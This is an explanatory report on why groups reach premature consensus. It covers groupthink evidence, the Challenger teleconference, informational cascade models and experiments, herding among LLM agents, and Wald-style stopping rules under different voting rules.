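Researchers usually cite Asch's experiments as evidence of normative influence, since the right answer was obvious. But his interviews showed that some subjects decided the others must be right, while others tried to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves. If fear of disapproval were the main cause, people should conform less when the majority cannot hear their answers. Bond and Smith expected this but did not find it. Only 14 of the 133 experiments they analyzed kept the answers from the majority, and they compared different experiments rather than people assigned at random. Their result therefore doesn't overturn Deutsch and Gerard's finding that belonging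 to a team raised conformity, but it leaves uncertain how much conformity is due to normative influence.

The experiments only partly support Janis's theory. They show that a unanimous majority can sway people within minutes, and that one open dissenter weakens its influence. But Asch's groups had little cohesion, and Bond and Smith found little difference between the influence of majorities made up of friends and those made up of strangers. Cohesion may therefore not be needed to explain why advisers keep quiet.

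### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, staff of Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. NASA planned to launch Challenger with seven people aboard at 9:38 the next morning, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Forecasters expected an overnight low of 18°F (−8°C), and Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would not work in such cold.

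Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, had particular reason to worry because in January 1985 he had inspected the boosters from the coldest launch until then. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, he recalls that hot gas had blown past the primary seals on two joints and left long arcs of blackened grease. In *Telecon Meeting*, he describes spending the day before the Challenger launch urging his managers not to launch below 53°F, and then preparing the material for the teleconference in a hurry.

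NASA was under pressure to launch. It had already postponed the flight three times and had called off another attempt that same day. It also hoped to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. The 53-degree limit would have meant waiting for warmer weather, and adopting it as a general rule would have restricted winter launches for years. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

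Thiokol first recommended against the launch. Its vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, presented the engineers' case, and the NASA managers challenged it. The company then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without polling the engineers, and the company told NASA to go ahead. The Online Ethics Center attributes Lund's reversal to pressure from both NASA and Thiokol's management. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch, killing everyone aboard.

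The officials who made the final launch decision had not taken part in the teleconference. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that they did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation, or that its engineers still opposed the launch after their managers had changed their position. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's manager at the launch site, learned only at the launch that the NASA staff on the call had not passed on the objections.

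The consensus was clearly premature by this report's definition. Records already on file showed heat damage to the seals on four of the 21 earlier launches at 61°F or above, but on every colder launch. The discussion that night focused on flights with damage, one of them in warm weather, which made the cold look less important than it was. Someone could have tabulated all the flights in an afternoon, which would have meant another short delay.

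It is harder to say whether this was groupthink. Esser and Lindoerfer took 88 statements from the commission's report that were evidence for or against the presence of Janis's conditions, symptoms and defects. Twice as many statements supported groupthink as contradicted it, and the ratio rose during the last 24 hours before the launch. However, the commission was investigating a disaster, so its report was likely to contain more about what went wrong. Two other analyses that Esser reviews relied on the same report and also found groupthink, but one identified all eight symptoms and the other only five. That disagreement makes it hard to put much weight on Esser and Lindoerfer's count.

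The larger problem for the groupthink explanation is that the engineers objected twice, in front of everyone on the call or in the room. Janis's theory requires members to come to share a comfortable belief in the launch, and the engineers did not. Their managers overruled them, and others failed to pass their views upwards. Pressing doubters and keeping bad news from the leader are both on Janis's list of symptoms, but an ordinary hierarchy with a demanding customer can also produce them.

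In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the cause arose long before the teleconference, as NASA and Thiokol slowly got used to damaged seals. Each time a shuttle came back with scorched seals, engineers and managers analysed the problem and judged the risk acceptable, so the next damaged seal looked normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. By the night of the teleconference, the participants expected anyone who wanted to stop a launch to bring numbers, which Boisjoly did not have. She thought the managers were mostly following their organisation's rules.

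The commission's history of the joint supports much of this. It describes managers at NASA and Thiokol who first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk of flight. Vaughan's account also explains why the warning carried so little weight, which a theory about group loyalty does not. It explains less well why, during the half hour off the line, a vice-president who had just recommended against the launch changed his mind without any new evidence about the seals. Pressure from his superiors and a customer explains that better, and neither explanation requires a cohesive group.

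The two accounts imply different remedies. If the meeting was at fault, a better chairman or a formal right to dissent, which NASA later introduced, might have saved the crew. If Vaughan is right, someone needed to challenge the accepted risk months earlier, when there was time to redesign the joint.

### Which links hold?

Finding symptoms of groupthink in a famous disaster cannot show that they caused it. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues made the most careful attempt to test the theory on historical cases. They used a standard set of statements to describe how the group behind each of ten decisions had worked, based on historians' accounts. They compared each description with an ideal pattern of groupthink and an ideal pattern of vigilant decision-making. The results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his original cases. Of three further cases he had suggested, Neville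 Chamberlain's appeasement of Hitler fitted groupthink, but two American rescue missions did not.

Tetlock and colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in the chain across the ten cases. The table below compares their results with those of the other studies Esser reviews.

| Proposed link | Historical cases | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion leads to groupthink | Weak or none | Weak or none |
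| A directive leader leads to groupthink | Supported | Mostly supported |
| Lack of methodical procedure leads to groupthink | Supported | Some support |
| Insulation leads to groupthink | Supported | One study, mixed |
| Threat or time pressure leads to groupthink | Not supported | Mixed for threat |
| Symptoms lead to defects of decision | Supported | Little direct evidence |
| Defects lead to bad outcomes | Supported in 19 crises | Disputed |

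Cohesion, the condition Janis emphasized most, has the weakest support. A 1994 meta-analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though it did not rule out some harm in large groups whose members simply liked one another. Several experiments found that cohesive groups censored themselves less. Esser counts this against the theory, but Janis had said both that closeness reduces the fear of speaking out and that self-censorship is a symptom of groupthink. His theory therefore seems compatible with either result, which makes it difficult to test.

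The evidence about leaders is more useful. In three of the experiments, each member received some facts that the others lacked, as in a hidden profile, so the researchers could count how many came up in discussion. In one, groups mentioned fewer facts under a directive leader, and in another, under a leader with a strong need for power. In the third, groups tended to accept a preference that a directive leader announced early, although their members privately agreed with the solution less than members of other groups did. So a leader can get a public consensus that private opinion does not support. The rule for agreeing may also matter. Kameda and Sugimori found that groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough.

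The negative result for time pressure should not count for much. The historical cases are few, and nearly all involved war or national crisis, so researchers had little chance to compare hurried groups with relaxed ones. The Cuban missile crisis, which Janis counted as a success, involved as much threat and urgency as any of the failures he studied. In Clark McCauley's reanalysis, which Esser describes, Kennedy's advisers quickly agreed that they needed a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink. They then weighed the possible responses carefully before settling on a naval blockade. The same people worked in both ways under the same threat, so urgency cannot be the whole explanation. The deadline experiments with hidden profiles are better evidence that hurry can do harm, but they did not test the causal chain Janis proposed.

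Reviewers disagree about whether groupthink makes decisions worse. A 1987 study co-authored by Janis examined 19 international crises and found that decisions with more defects had worse results for American interests. Turner and Pratkanis, however, conclude that few experiments have produced the poor decisions that are supposed to characterize groupthink, and they cite a 1984 experiment by Callaway and Esser as one that found no such harm. Esser cites the same experiment as partial support. The original analysis found no effect, but after the researchers regrouped the participants by how cohesive they said their groups were, highly cohesive groups without a proper procedure did worse. Because this pattern appeared only after regrouping, it is weak evidence and would need to be tested in another experiment.

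Part of the trouble is that groupthink is hard to measure. Won-Woo Park's 1990 review found that most studies only partly supported the theory, and that each had tested some of its conditions against some of its consequences. Park also noted that many symptoms are private beliefs, which an observer can't see. Questionnaires have not solved this problem. One study used a commercial questionnaire with a separate scale for each symptom, but the reliability of those scales ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect, so the answers hardly distinguished one symptom from another.

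Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued in 1993 that researchers had been too generous to groupthink theory. If Janis described a single syndrome, they said, its parts should occur together, and a study that finds only some of them counts against it. They wanted to replace groupthink with a broader model of group problem-solving. Esser replies that groupthink may be like an illness that a doctor can diagnose without every symptom, and that some symptoms don't apply everywhere, since a group without an enemy has nobody to stereotype. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a rule that requires at least five of the eight symptoms accepts 93 different combinations.

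### Symptoms without the conditions

In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron argued that Janis was right about the symptoms of groupthink but wrong about where they occur. Self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and a false sense of agreement turn up in all sorts of groups, including ones with little cohesion, no crisis and little at stake. Baron replaced Janis's conditions with three that are much more common: members identify with the group, can tell which view it favours, and are unsure of their own judgment.

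This would explain why experimenters who manipulated cohesion found so little effect, since their comparison groups would have shown the symptoms too. It partly fits Asch's results, because his subjects conformed among strangers, and Bond and Smith found more conformity when the lines were harder to tell apart.

Baron's argument also makes groupthink a poor explanation of any particular failure. Suppose that 30 of 100 important decisions turn out badly, and that the symptoms appear in 80% of the failures and 70% of the successes. An investigator who looks only at the failures will find symptoms in 24 of the 30 and may conclude that groupthink was the cause. But 49 of the successful groups also had symptoms, so groups with symptoms would fail 33% of the time, barely above the 30% rate for all groups. These percentages are invented. A researcher would need real ones to show that groupthink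 explains failed decisions, and they can't be calculated from collections made up mostly of famous disasters.

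## How can rational people follow one another into error?

A group whose members choose in turn can settle on a wrong answer if they can see what earlier people chose but not why. This can happen even if they feel no loyalty to one another, fear nobody's disapproval and have all the time they want. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a paper submitted to several journals. A referee at the third journal who learns that the first two rejected it has good reason to lean towards rejection, whatever he thinks of the paper himself. An informational cascade begins when the evidence in earlier choices outweighs any one person's private signal, so that each new person rationally ignores that signal and copies the earlier choices. Abhijit Banerjee reached the same idea independently and published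 it the same year.

### The third person in the queue

Suppose people choose between A and B one at a time. One option is right, and at the start both are equally likely to be the right one. Each person receives an independent private signal that points to the right option with probability p, where p is above one half. People care only about being right, and they see every earlier choice. Anyone who finds the two options equally likely tosses a coin.

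By Bayes' rule, a signal for A multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p), and a signal for B divides them by the same number. If p is 2/3, each signal doubles or halves the odds.

Ada goes first and follows her signal, so her choice reveals it. Ben goes second. If Ada chose A and Ben's signal also favours A, the odds on A are 4 to 1 and he chooses A. If his signal favours B, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. The two of them can therefore produce these results:

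| First two choices | Probability if A is right | Probability if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9 | 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9 |
| Both B | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| One of each | 2/9 | 2/9 |

Cleo chooses third. If she sees that the first two people chose A, the odds on A are 5 to 2 before she looks at her own signal. A signal for B halves the odds to 5 to 4, but A still has a 56% chance of being right, so she chooses A. Everyone after her knows she would have chosen A with either signal, so they learn nothing from her choice. The fourth person therefore starts with the same 5 to 2 odds and also chooses A, as does everyone after that.

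This does not depend on the value of 2/3. For any p, two choices of A and a private signal for B leave Cleo with odds on A of

(1 + p) / (2 − p),

which is above 1 whenever p is above one half.

Ada and Ben choose differently with probability 2/9. Their choices then cancel, and Cleo is in the position Ada was in. The chance that ten people choose without starting a cascade is therefore (2/9)⁵, or about 1 in 1,800.

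### How often the crowd is wrong

Each pair of people starts a correct cascade with probability 5/9 and a wrong one with probability 2/9. Otherwise, the next pair starts afresh. The eventual cascade is therefore wrong with probability 2/7, or 29%. One person alone is wrong a third of the time, so watching even an unlimited number of predecessors lowers the error rate by less than five percentage points.

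The same people would do much better if they decided without seeing one another's choices. If three of them chose separately and took a majority vote, they would be wrong 26% of the time, which is a lower error rate than a queue of any length achieves. Eleven would be wrong 12% of the time, and 101 less than once in a thousand. People in a queue have just as much information between them, but only the first few people's signals affect anyone else's choice.

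If people could see earlier signals as well as earlier choices, they would almost certainly converge on the right answer eventually. With signal accuracy p at 2/3, seeing only choices gives later people about a seventh of the improvement that seeing the signals too would eventually bring. More accurate signals raise that share, but it never reaches one half, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021). A cascade is therefore a premature consensus whenever people could easily state their signals.

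However, nobody in the queue has a reason to prevent it. If Cleo followed her own signal instead of the two people who chose A before her, her chance of being right would fall from 5/9 to 4/9, and only the people behind her would benefit.

Rational people can follow one another into error largely because a choice may reveal little about the confidence behind it. Someone who must pick A or B may give the same answer at 56% confidence as at 95%. If everyone instead announced a probability, the next person could work out the signal behind it, and no cascade would form. In Banerjee's model, however, herds can form even though people can choose any point on a line. Some people receive a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they cannot tell which. Because only the exact right point earns a reward, copying an earlier person's point can be the best choice, and the crowd may gather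 on a point that came from noise.

### Why a long queue is easy to turn

Suppose a hundred people have chosen A in a cascade, and then a newspaper publishes one test result that favours B and is as reliable as a private signal. The odds on A fall from 5:2 to 5:4. If the next person's own signal also favours B, the odds fall to 5:8 and she chooses B. If her signal favours A, she chooses A. Her choice again depends on her own signal, so the people behind her can learn from it.

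The hundred choices are no stronger evidence than the first two because the other 98 people were copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity enforced by punishing deviants, where a larger crowd is harder to shift. A committee that reverses itself after one modest piece of news may have been in a cascade, since a group whose members feared punishment would be more likely to hold firm.

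Extra evidence can make a crowd more likely to be wrong if it is published before anyone chooses. Suppose the newspaper first publishes the result of a test slightly more accurate than a private signal. Ada will follow the test whatever her own signal, and so will everyone after her. The crowd is then wrong almost a third of the time instead of two times in seven, because everyone relies on the test alone. The same thing happens if the first person to choose is known to be slightly better informed than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention in their 2021 survey that judges in the ancient Sanhedrin voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still use similar orders.

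### People and urns

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory in 1997. One urn held two balls marked a and one marked b, and the other held one a and two b's. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and participants took turns drawing a ball from it in private and announcing which urn they thought it was. A draw pointed to the right urn two times in three, as in the example above. Cascades, some of them on the wrong urn, formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the sequence of draws made one possible.

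The 2021 survey also cites evidence from beyond laboratory studies of students. In an experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade, financial professionals followed other people's incorrect choices rather than their own signals. Patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused the same kidneys, although nobody can be sure how much each patient privately knew.

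Later work suggests that people copy less than the model predicts. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-analysis of cascade experiments, which found that people follow their own signal too often. On average, they went against it only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified switching. Cleo's odds are only 5 to 4, so a typical participant in her place would probably follow their own signal. A 2022 refinement, also cited in *Learning Through Imitation*, found that people overrate their signal only when it conflicts with the crowd. Only those cases matter for a cascade, because otherwise the signal and the crowd lead to the same choice.

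This stubbornness hurts the individual somewhat but helps the people who come later. Suppose Ben always follows his own signal when it conflicts with Ada's choice, and everyone knows this. Two matching choices then reveal two matching signals, and the eventual cascade is wrong one time in five instead of two in seven. So it probably takes more evidence to start a human cascade than the basic model predicts.

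### When people can wait

In the basic model, everyone has a fixed place in the queue. Committee members can usually decide when to speak, and they often benefit from letting others go first. If Ada acts at once, she is right two times in three. If she waits until two others have acted on their own signals, she can go with the majority of the three signals and be right 74% of the time. If a right choice is worth $1,000 more than a wrong one, waiting is worth about $74 to her. If the others make the same calculation, nobody goes first.

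The 2021 survey reviews several models of how this stand-off might end. In Zhang's 1997 model, some people have more accurate signals than others, and each person knows only how accurate their own is. The better informed have less to gain from waiting, so the best informed person acts first, and everyone else immediately copies her. An observer who sees a long delay and then a rush might think the evidence is overwhelming, although the rush is based on one person's signal.

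Waiting can also stop a group from acting at all. In a model by Chamley and Gale (1994), only some people get the chance to invest. More people get it when conditions are good, so having the chance is itself good news. Each person with the chance invests at once with some probability and otherwise waits. If few others invest, those still waiting conclude that few others had the chance, which suggests that conditions are bad. Investment can then stop even though conditions are good, because people mistake others who are waiting for people who never had the chance. Similarly, several people in a meeting might share a worry, but each take the others' silence to mean that there is nothing to worry about.

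Gul and Lundholm (1995) show that a burst of similar decisions can occur without a cascade. People in their model choose from a continuous range and are worse off the longer they wait, so each choice fully reveals what the person believes and no information is lost. Later choices resemble earlier ones because people learn from the earlier ones. With two people, the decisions also cluster in time. In larger groups, only the last two decisions do, so a cascade better explains a sudden rush by many people.

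A deadline removes the reason to keep waiting, because there will be no further choices to observe after it. Suppose three people must each choose by noon, each has a signal that is right two-thirds of the time, and there is no penalty for waiting. Each would like to go last, so all three may wait until noon and then choose at once, each using only their own signal. Cleo would have been right 70% of the time if she had gone third, but now she is right only 67% of the time. The accuracy of a majority vote rises from 70% to 74%, because the three choices are now independent. This simple example assumes that the members do not talk, so it leaves out the harm a deadline does when it cuts short an exchange of facts.

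Letting people choose repeatedly does not necessarily solve the problem, even though they could use the early rounds to show one another their signals. In the experiment in *Learning Through Imitation*, participants guess the colour of an urn over several rounds, and each draw matches the urn's colour 60% of the time. The paper points out that they could report their latest draw in every round but the last. According to *Rational groupthink*, a theoretical paper, people who each want to be right in every round will not do this. If their signals follow a normal distribution, a group of any size that sees only one another's choices learns more slowly than four people who see one another's signals. Members can keep making the same choice for long periods while their private evidence accumulates unused.

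### Language models in the queue

The closest thing to an urn experiment with LLMs is *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), which tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In a medical task, the model chose between two diagnoses. It received one symptom, which pointed to the right diagnosis two times in three, and the opinions of one to three colleagues, each as reliable as the symptom. The evidence and advisers were right 55% of the time in a legal task and 70% of the time in an investment task.

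When the evidence favoured one option, the models chose it between 85% and 100% of the time. When their own signal and the advisers' opinions cancelled out exactly, they sided with their own signal 61% of the time in the investment task, 54% in the medical task and 40% in the legal task.

The researchers also estimated how much weight the models gave to each source, where 1 is the weight that Bayes' rule requires. In the legal task, advisers received a weight of about 1.55 and the model's own signal 0.81. In the other two tasks every weight was below 1. *Disentangling the Drivers* interprets this as a shift towards something like normative influence when information is poor. The difference looks smaller when one converts the weights into the accuracy that each source would need to justify them:

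| Task | Stated accuracy of every source | Model treats its own signal as | Model treats an adviser as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 54% accurate | 58% accurate |
| Medical | 67% | 60% accurate | 61% accurate |
| Investment | 70% | 67% accurate | 65% accurate |

On this reading, the models gave slightly too much weight to weak advisers and too little to good ones, as if they had only partly adjusted for how reliable the advisers were. This could happen without any wish for approval. The level of uncertainty and the subject matter also changed together, so something about legal cases could explain part of the difference.

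The experiment leaves out the most important part of a cascade, which is that later advisers may only be copying earlier ones. Its scripted advisers were independent sources, so three who agreed were stronger evidence than one. The results do not show whether a model would notice copying and give the repeated advice less weight.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Music Lab experiment, in which thousands of people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets, some of which showed earlier downloads. Each AI agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents judged the songs independently. In 16 other populations of 720 agents each, the agents chose in turn and saw how many recommendations each song had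 received from earlier agents. Half of these populations also saw the most recommended songs listed first.

Displaying the counts made every model's recommendations diverge from its independent judgments. On average, the divergence was about nine times that of the human participants when the songs were in random order, and about four times when the most popular came first. In the latter case, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did, for all 13 models. Among people, popularity had gradually moved back towards the songs' independent appeal, but the LLM populations were less able to correct themselves in this way.

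The comparison with people is rough, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. The human participants listened to music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics. Taste in songs has no right answer, so the experiment measures distance from independent judgment rather than error. Because each agent read only four songs, a song with an unlucky start might never get another reader, and so stay unpopular even if the agents judged what they read independently.

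More capable models herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence when the popular songs were listed first, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports the opposite pattern in chains of agents that judge applications. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. But size is only a rough guide to capability, and agents with the same training might have agreed about the same application without influencing one another. The song experiment is better evidence on this point because it measured how each model behaved without social information.

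Other tests are less alarming. In simulated asset markets, LLM traders ignored their private signals in at most 5% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when the LLMs did so, they traded against the crowd. This is less surprising in a price-driven market, because the price already reflects earlier trades and traders gain less by copying them. *Bias Cascade* (2026) includes a task in which eight agents receive signals and act over eight rounds. Showing them the history of earlier actions had the expected effect in about 48% of tests, no effect in 20% and the reverse effect in the rest. LLM agents can herd, but how much depends on the model and the task, so developers would have to measure it in their own system.

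### Early favourites without any secrets

Cascades arise because private signals stay hidden, but full disclosure can also create a false consensus, as Gao and Bai (2025) show in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*. They simulated ten managers who repeatedly hired from ten groups of candidates. In each round, a manager picked a group and learned whether the hire succeeded. Some managers learned only from their own hires, while others saw every choice and every result in the network.

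The first managers were Bayesian programs. Each estimated every group's success rate and tracked how uncertain each estimate was. To make a hire, it drew a plausible success rate for each group at random and chose the group with the highest draw. With this method, called Thompson sampling, the programs try uncertain options often at first and less often as evidence builds up. Gao and Bai then replaced the programs with GPT-4o agents, and later with 2,000 online participants whose bonuses depended on successful hires.

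If one group of candidates really was better, sharing helped all three kinds of manager:

| Managers | Rounds | Extra success from sharing, when one group was best | Hiring with sharing, when all groups were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian programs | 1,000 | 2.1% | A few groups received over half the hires, some under 1% |
| GPT-4o agents | 200 | 4.75% | One group received about 80% of hires |
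| Online participants | 50 | 17% | One group received over half the final hires in more than 78% of trials |

In the last column, every group had the same success rate. Without sharing, each group received about a tenth of the Bayesian programs' hires and between 5% and 15% of GPT-4o's. With sharing, the managers converged on favourite groups that were no better than the rest.

This happens because sharing results exposes everyone to the same luck. Suppose the first three hires from one group all fail by chance. If ten managers work alone, one may avoid the group while the other nine still try it. If they share results, all ten avoid it, though none has ignored evidence or reasoned badly. The group then has few chances to show that it was unlucky, while the managers keep hiring from the group they favour and see some of those hires succeed.

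A later preprint of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds hiring professionals, who show the same pattern. Lack of recruiting experience is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the online participants concentrated their hires.

Gao and Bai conclude that GPT-4o agents produced the most inequality. That comparison is weaker than the main result, because the three kinds of manager worked for different numbers of rounds and the researchers' software summarized the evidence for the agents.

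Whether these managers made an error is also debatable. When all the groups were equal, the Bayesian programs that shared made as many successful hires as those that did not. Employers lost nothing, so for them the consensus was not premature. The harm fell on the candidates whom nobody hired. Such a consensus harms the group itself if the neglected option is better. The 2021 survey gives an example by Cao, Han and Hirshleifer in which option a pays either 1 or −1 and option b either 2 or −2. If early results show that a pays 1, and people's signals about b are not encouraging, everyone may keep choosing a and never find out that b pays 2.

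In Gao and Bai's experiments, sharing raised success when one group was better, so the managers usually found that group. Concentration fell when the researchers made the managers explore more, gave them optimistic expectations about untried groups, or increased the number of groups, but none of these changes removed it.

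## When should a group stop deliberating, and what does a deadline do?

Evidence usually takes time, effort or money to gather, and if a group keeps gathering it, the next piece will eventually be worth less than what it takes to get. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when someone who gathers evidence one piece at a time should stop. His solution, the sequential test, also suits a group whose members want the same outcome, share everything they learn and share the burden of gathering evidence.

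### The price of another piece of evidence

Suppose options A and B are equally likely to be right at the start, and each piece of evidence independently points to the right one 70% of the time. A piece for A cancels a piece for B, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If the group stops as soon as one option leads by k pieces, it chooses correctly with probability

0.7ᵏ / (0.7ᵏ + 0.3ᵏ).

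The right option's lead grows by an average of 0.4 per piece (0.7 minus 0.3), so the expected number of pieces is the option's average lead at the end divided by 0.4.

| Lead required | Accuracy | Expected pieces | Accuracy gained per extra piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a guess) | 50% | 0 | |
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 20 points |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 5.9 points |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 1.4 points |

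If a right answer is worth $1,000 more than a wrong one, each percentage point of accuracy is worth $10. If each piece of evidence costs $40, the group should wait until one answer leads by two pieces. That leaves $707 on average after costs, compared with $660 for a lead of one and $671 for a lead of three. If each piece costs $100, the group should stop after the first and accept a 30% chance of error. Stopping that early would be premature at $20 a piece, when the group should wait for a lead of three.

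A group needs much less evidence if it stops once the evidence clearly favors one option. Stopping at a lead of three pieces gives 92.7% accuracy after an average of 6.4 pieces. A group that fixed the number of pieces in advance would need thirteen to do better.

The required lead stays the same however long the discussion has lasted. If twenty pieces of evidence are evenly split, the group is back where it started and can't recover the time it has used. This assumes members know how reliable the evidence is. If they don't, a long tie suggests the evidence is weak, which can be a good reason to give up sooner.

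A deadline can only hurt a group like this. If pieces cost $40 and the group has time for at most three, its accuracy falls from 84.5% to 78.4% and its average return from $707 to $687. A deadline can help only if something else is stopping the group from choosing well, such as members hiding what they know or leaving the work to others.

### How one impatient member can end a discussion

Members of a real committee seldom agree about when to stop. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012) adapts Wald's test to a group with this problem. The members see the same evidence and interpret it the same way, but they differ in which option they favour and how much they mind delay. At any moment each member can vote for A, vote for B or abstain. The discussion ends when enough of them vote for the same option.

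In this model, a member who expects others to rush has a reason to rush too. Suppose A leads by one, and a member who pays $40 for each further piece of evidence would ideally wait for a lead of two. If the others will also wait for a lead of two in either direction, continuing is worth $47 to her. If they will settle for B as soon as B leads by one, continuing is worth only $34. If they will settle for B as soon as the count is level, one more piece of evidence costs her $40 and adds nothing to her chance of being right, so she should vote for A immediately.

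Under majority rule, one very impatient member can set off this kind of race. Suppose two members of a five-person committee lean towards A, two lean towards B, and the fifth will vote for almost anything to end the meeting. Either pair can win with the fifth member's vote, so each has reason to act first. The committee may decide almost at once, even though four members would have preferred to hear more. If the rule requires four votes, the fifth member's support is not enough for either pair, and the discussion can continue.

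A very patient member has much less influence, because the others can decide without her unless the rule requires unanimity. A supermajority rule therefore protects the committee from one hasty member without letting one patient member prolong the discussion indefinitely.

This doesn't make supermajority rules better in general. The collapse depends on members expecting one another to hurry, and Chan and Suen find that the same committee can have more than one equilibrium. If members differ only in their preferences, or only in their patience, most prefer majority rule. Supermajority rules also tend to produce too much discussion, although in one of Chan and Suen's examples nearly everyone except the impatient members prefers too much discussion to too little.

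### When disagreement improves accuracy

In *Sequential Deliberation* (2010), Lizzeri and Yariv built a similar model of a jury and found that jurors with more diverse standards of proof deliberate longer. The two pairs of researchers later merged their work in *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018), which reports that more diverse preferences, more patient members and voting rules closer to unanimity each lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions.

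To see why diversity has this effect, suppose two people must agree. One would choose A at a lead of one but B only at a lead of three, and the other has the opposite standards. They agree only when one option leads by three, so they are right 92.7% of the time after an average of 6.4 pieces. Two people who both wanted a lead of two would be right 84.5% of the time after 3.4 pieces. (This simplifies the model, in which members adjust their standards to one another.)

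The diverse pair is more accurate, but at $40 a piece its average return is $671, compared with $707 for the like-minded pair. People who live with the decision but do not pay for the meeting would still prefer the diverse pair. Defendants, patients and the public may often be in this position.

Lizzeri and Yariv also distinguish the rule for ending discussion from the voting rule for choosing an option. When the burden of discussion is low enough, their jurors continue until they all agree, so the voting rule makes no difference, but the rule for ending discussion still matters. In the 2018 paper, members of a balanced committee would all rather let a moderate chairman decide when to stop than require unanimity.

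The benefit of diversity depends on whether evidence can settle the disagreement. Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026), in *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, give the example of Jane, who must choose with two others between the status quo, which pays nothing, and a change that is equally likely to cost her 1 or earn her 6. She would pay up to 0.5 to learn which if she were deciding alone. She would pay up to 3 in a group that would otherwise reject the change but would follow her preference once the facts were known, and nothing in a group that would adopt the change regardless.

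Figueroa and colleagues tested the idea on students at a Colombian university, each grouped with two computer players. When information could change which option a student preferred, students were more willing to vote to receive it if they expected disagreement without it, and less willing if they expected disagreement after receiving it. The results were inconclusive when the information could not change the student's preference. A committee whose members have opposed interests may therefore vote to learn less, because each side fears what the others will do with the information.

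### A test with identical interests

Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, ran a laboratory version of Wald's problem with 254 participants at Princeton. A computer chose one of two states at random, and participants earned $2 for guessing it correctly. They watched a display of each state's probability that became more informative over time, and paid 40 cents a minute to keep watching. Some participants decided alone. Others were in groups of three who saw the same display, received the same payment, and needed either two or three matching votes to stop.

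The best policy was to stop when one state reached 81%, whatever the voting rule:

| Who decided | Average certainty when stopping | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 77% | 34 seconds |
| Two of three | 73% | 23 seconds |
| All three | 82% | 47 seconds |
| Best policy | 81% | 39 seconds |

A group that requires unanimity has to wait for its most demanding member. Reshidi and colleagues simulated groups of three by combining the choices of people who had decided alone. Real groups that required unanimity behaved almost exactly like the simulated ones, but real majority-rule groups stopped much earlier than their simulated counterparts, so majority rule had made people hastier.

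Reshidi and colleagues suggest two reasons. Under majority rule, two quick voters can end the round before the third votes, so people who want a say may hurry. Members may also expect the others to lower their standards as time passes, which makes waiting less attractive for much the same reason as in Chan and Suen's model. Participants lowered their standards over time. For people deciding alone, waiting another minute raised their readiness to stop about as much as an extra 4.5 percentage points of certainty. But the experiment did not directly separate the two explanations.

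By this report's definition, the average majority decision was premature, though the loss was small. Unanimous groups gained nine points of certainty but took twice as long, so after accounting for time they did better than majority groups by only about two cents on a $2 question. The version published in 2025, *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups*, likewise reports that majority rule was faster and less accurate and that groups did better overall under unanimity.

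In other sessions, participants had to choose the observation time in advance, and they chose too long a time. People deciding alone picked 42 seconds on average, when 30 would have been best. Majority groups watched for 36 seconds and were 74% certain on average, slightly more than the majority groups that could stop at any time. A fixed discussion period may therefore keep a hasty committee from deciding too early, but it may also make the committee sit through evidence it does not need.

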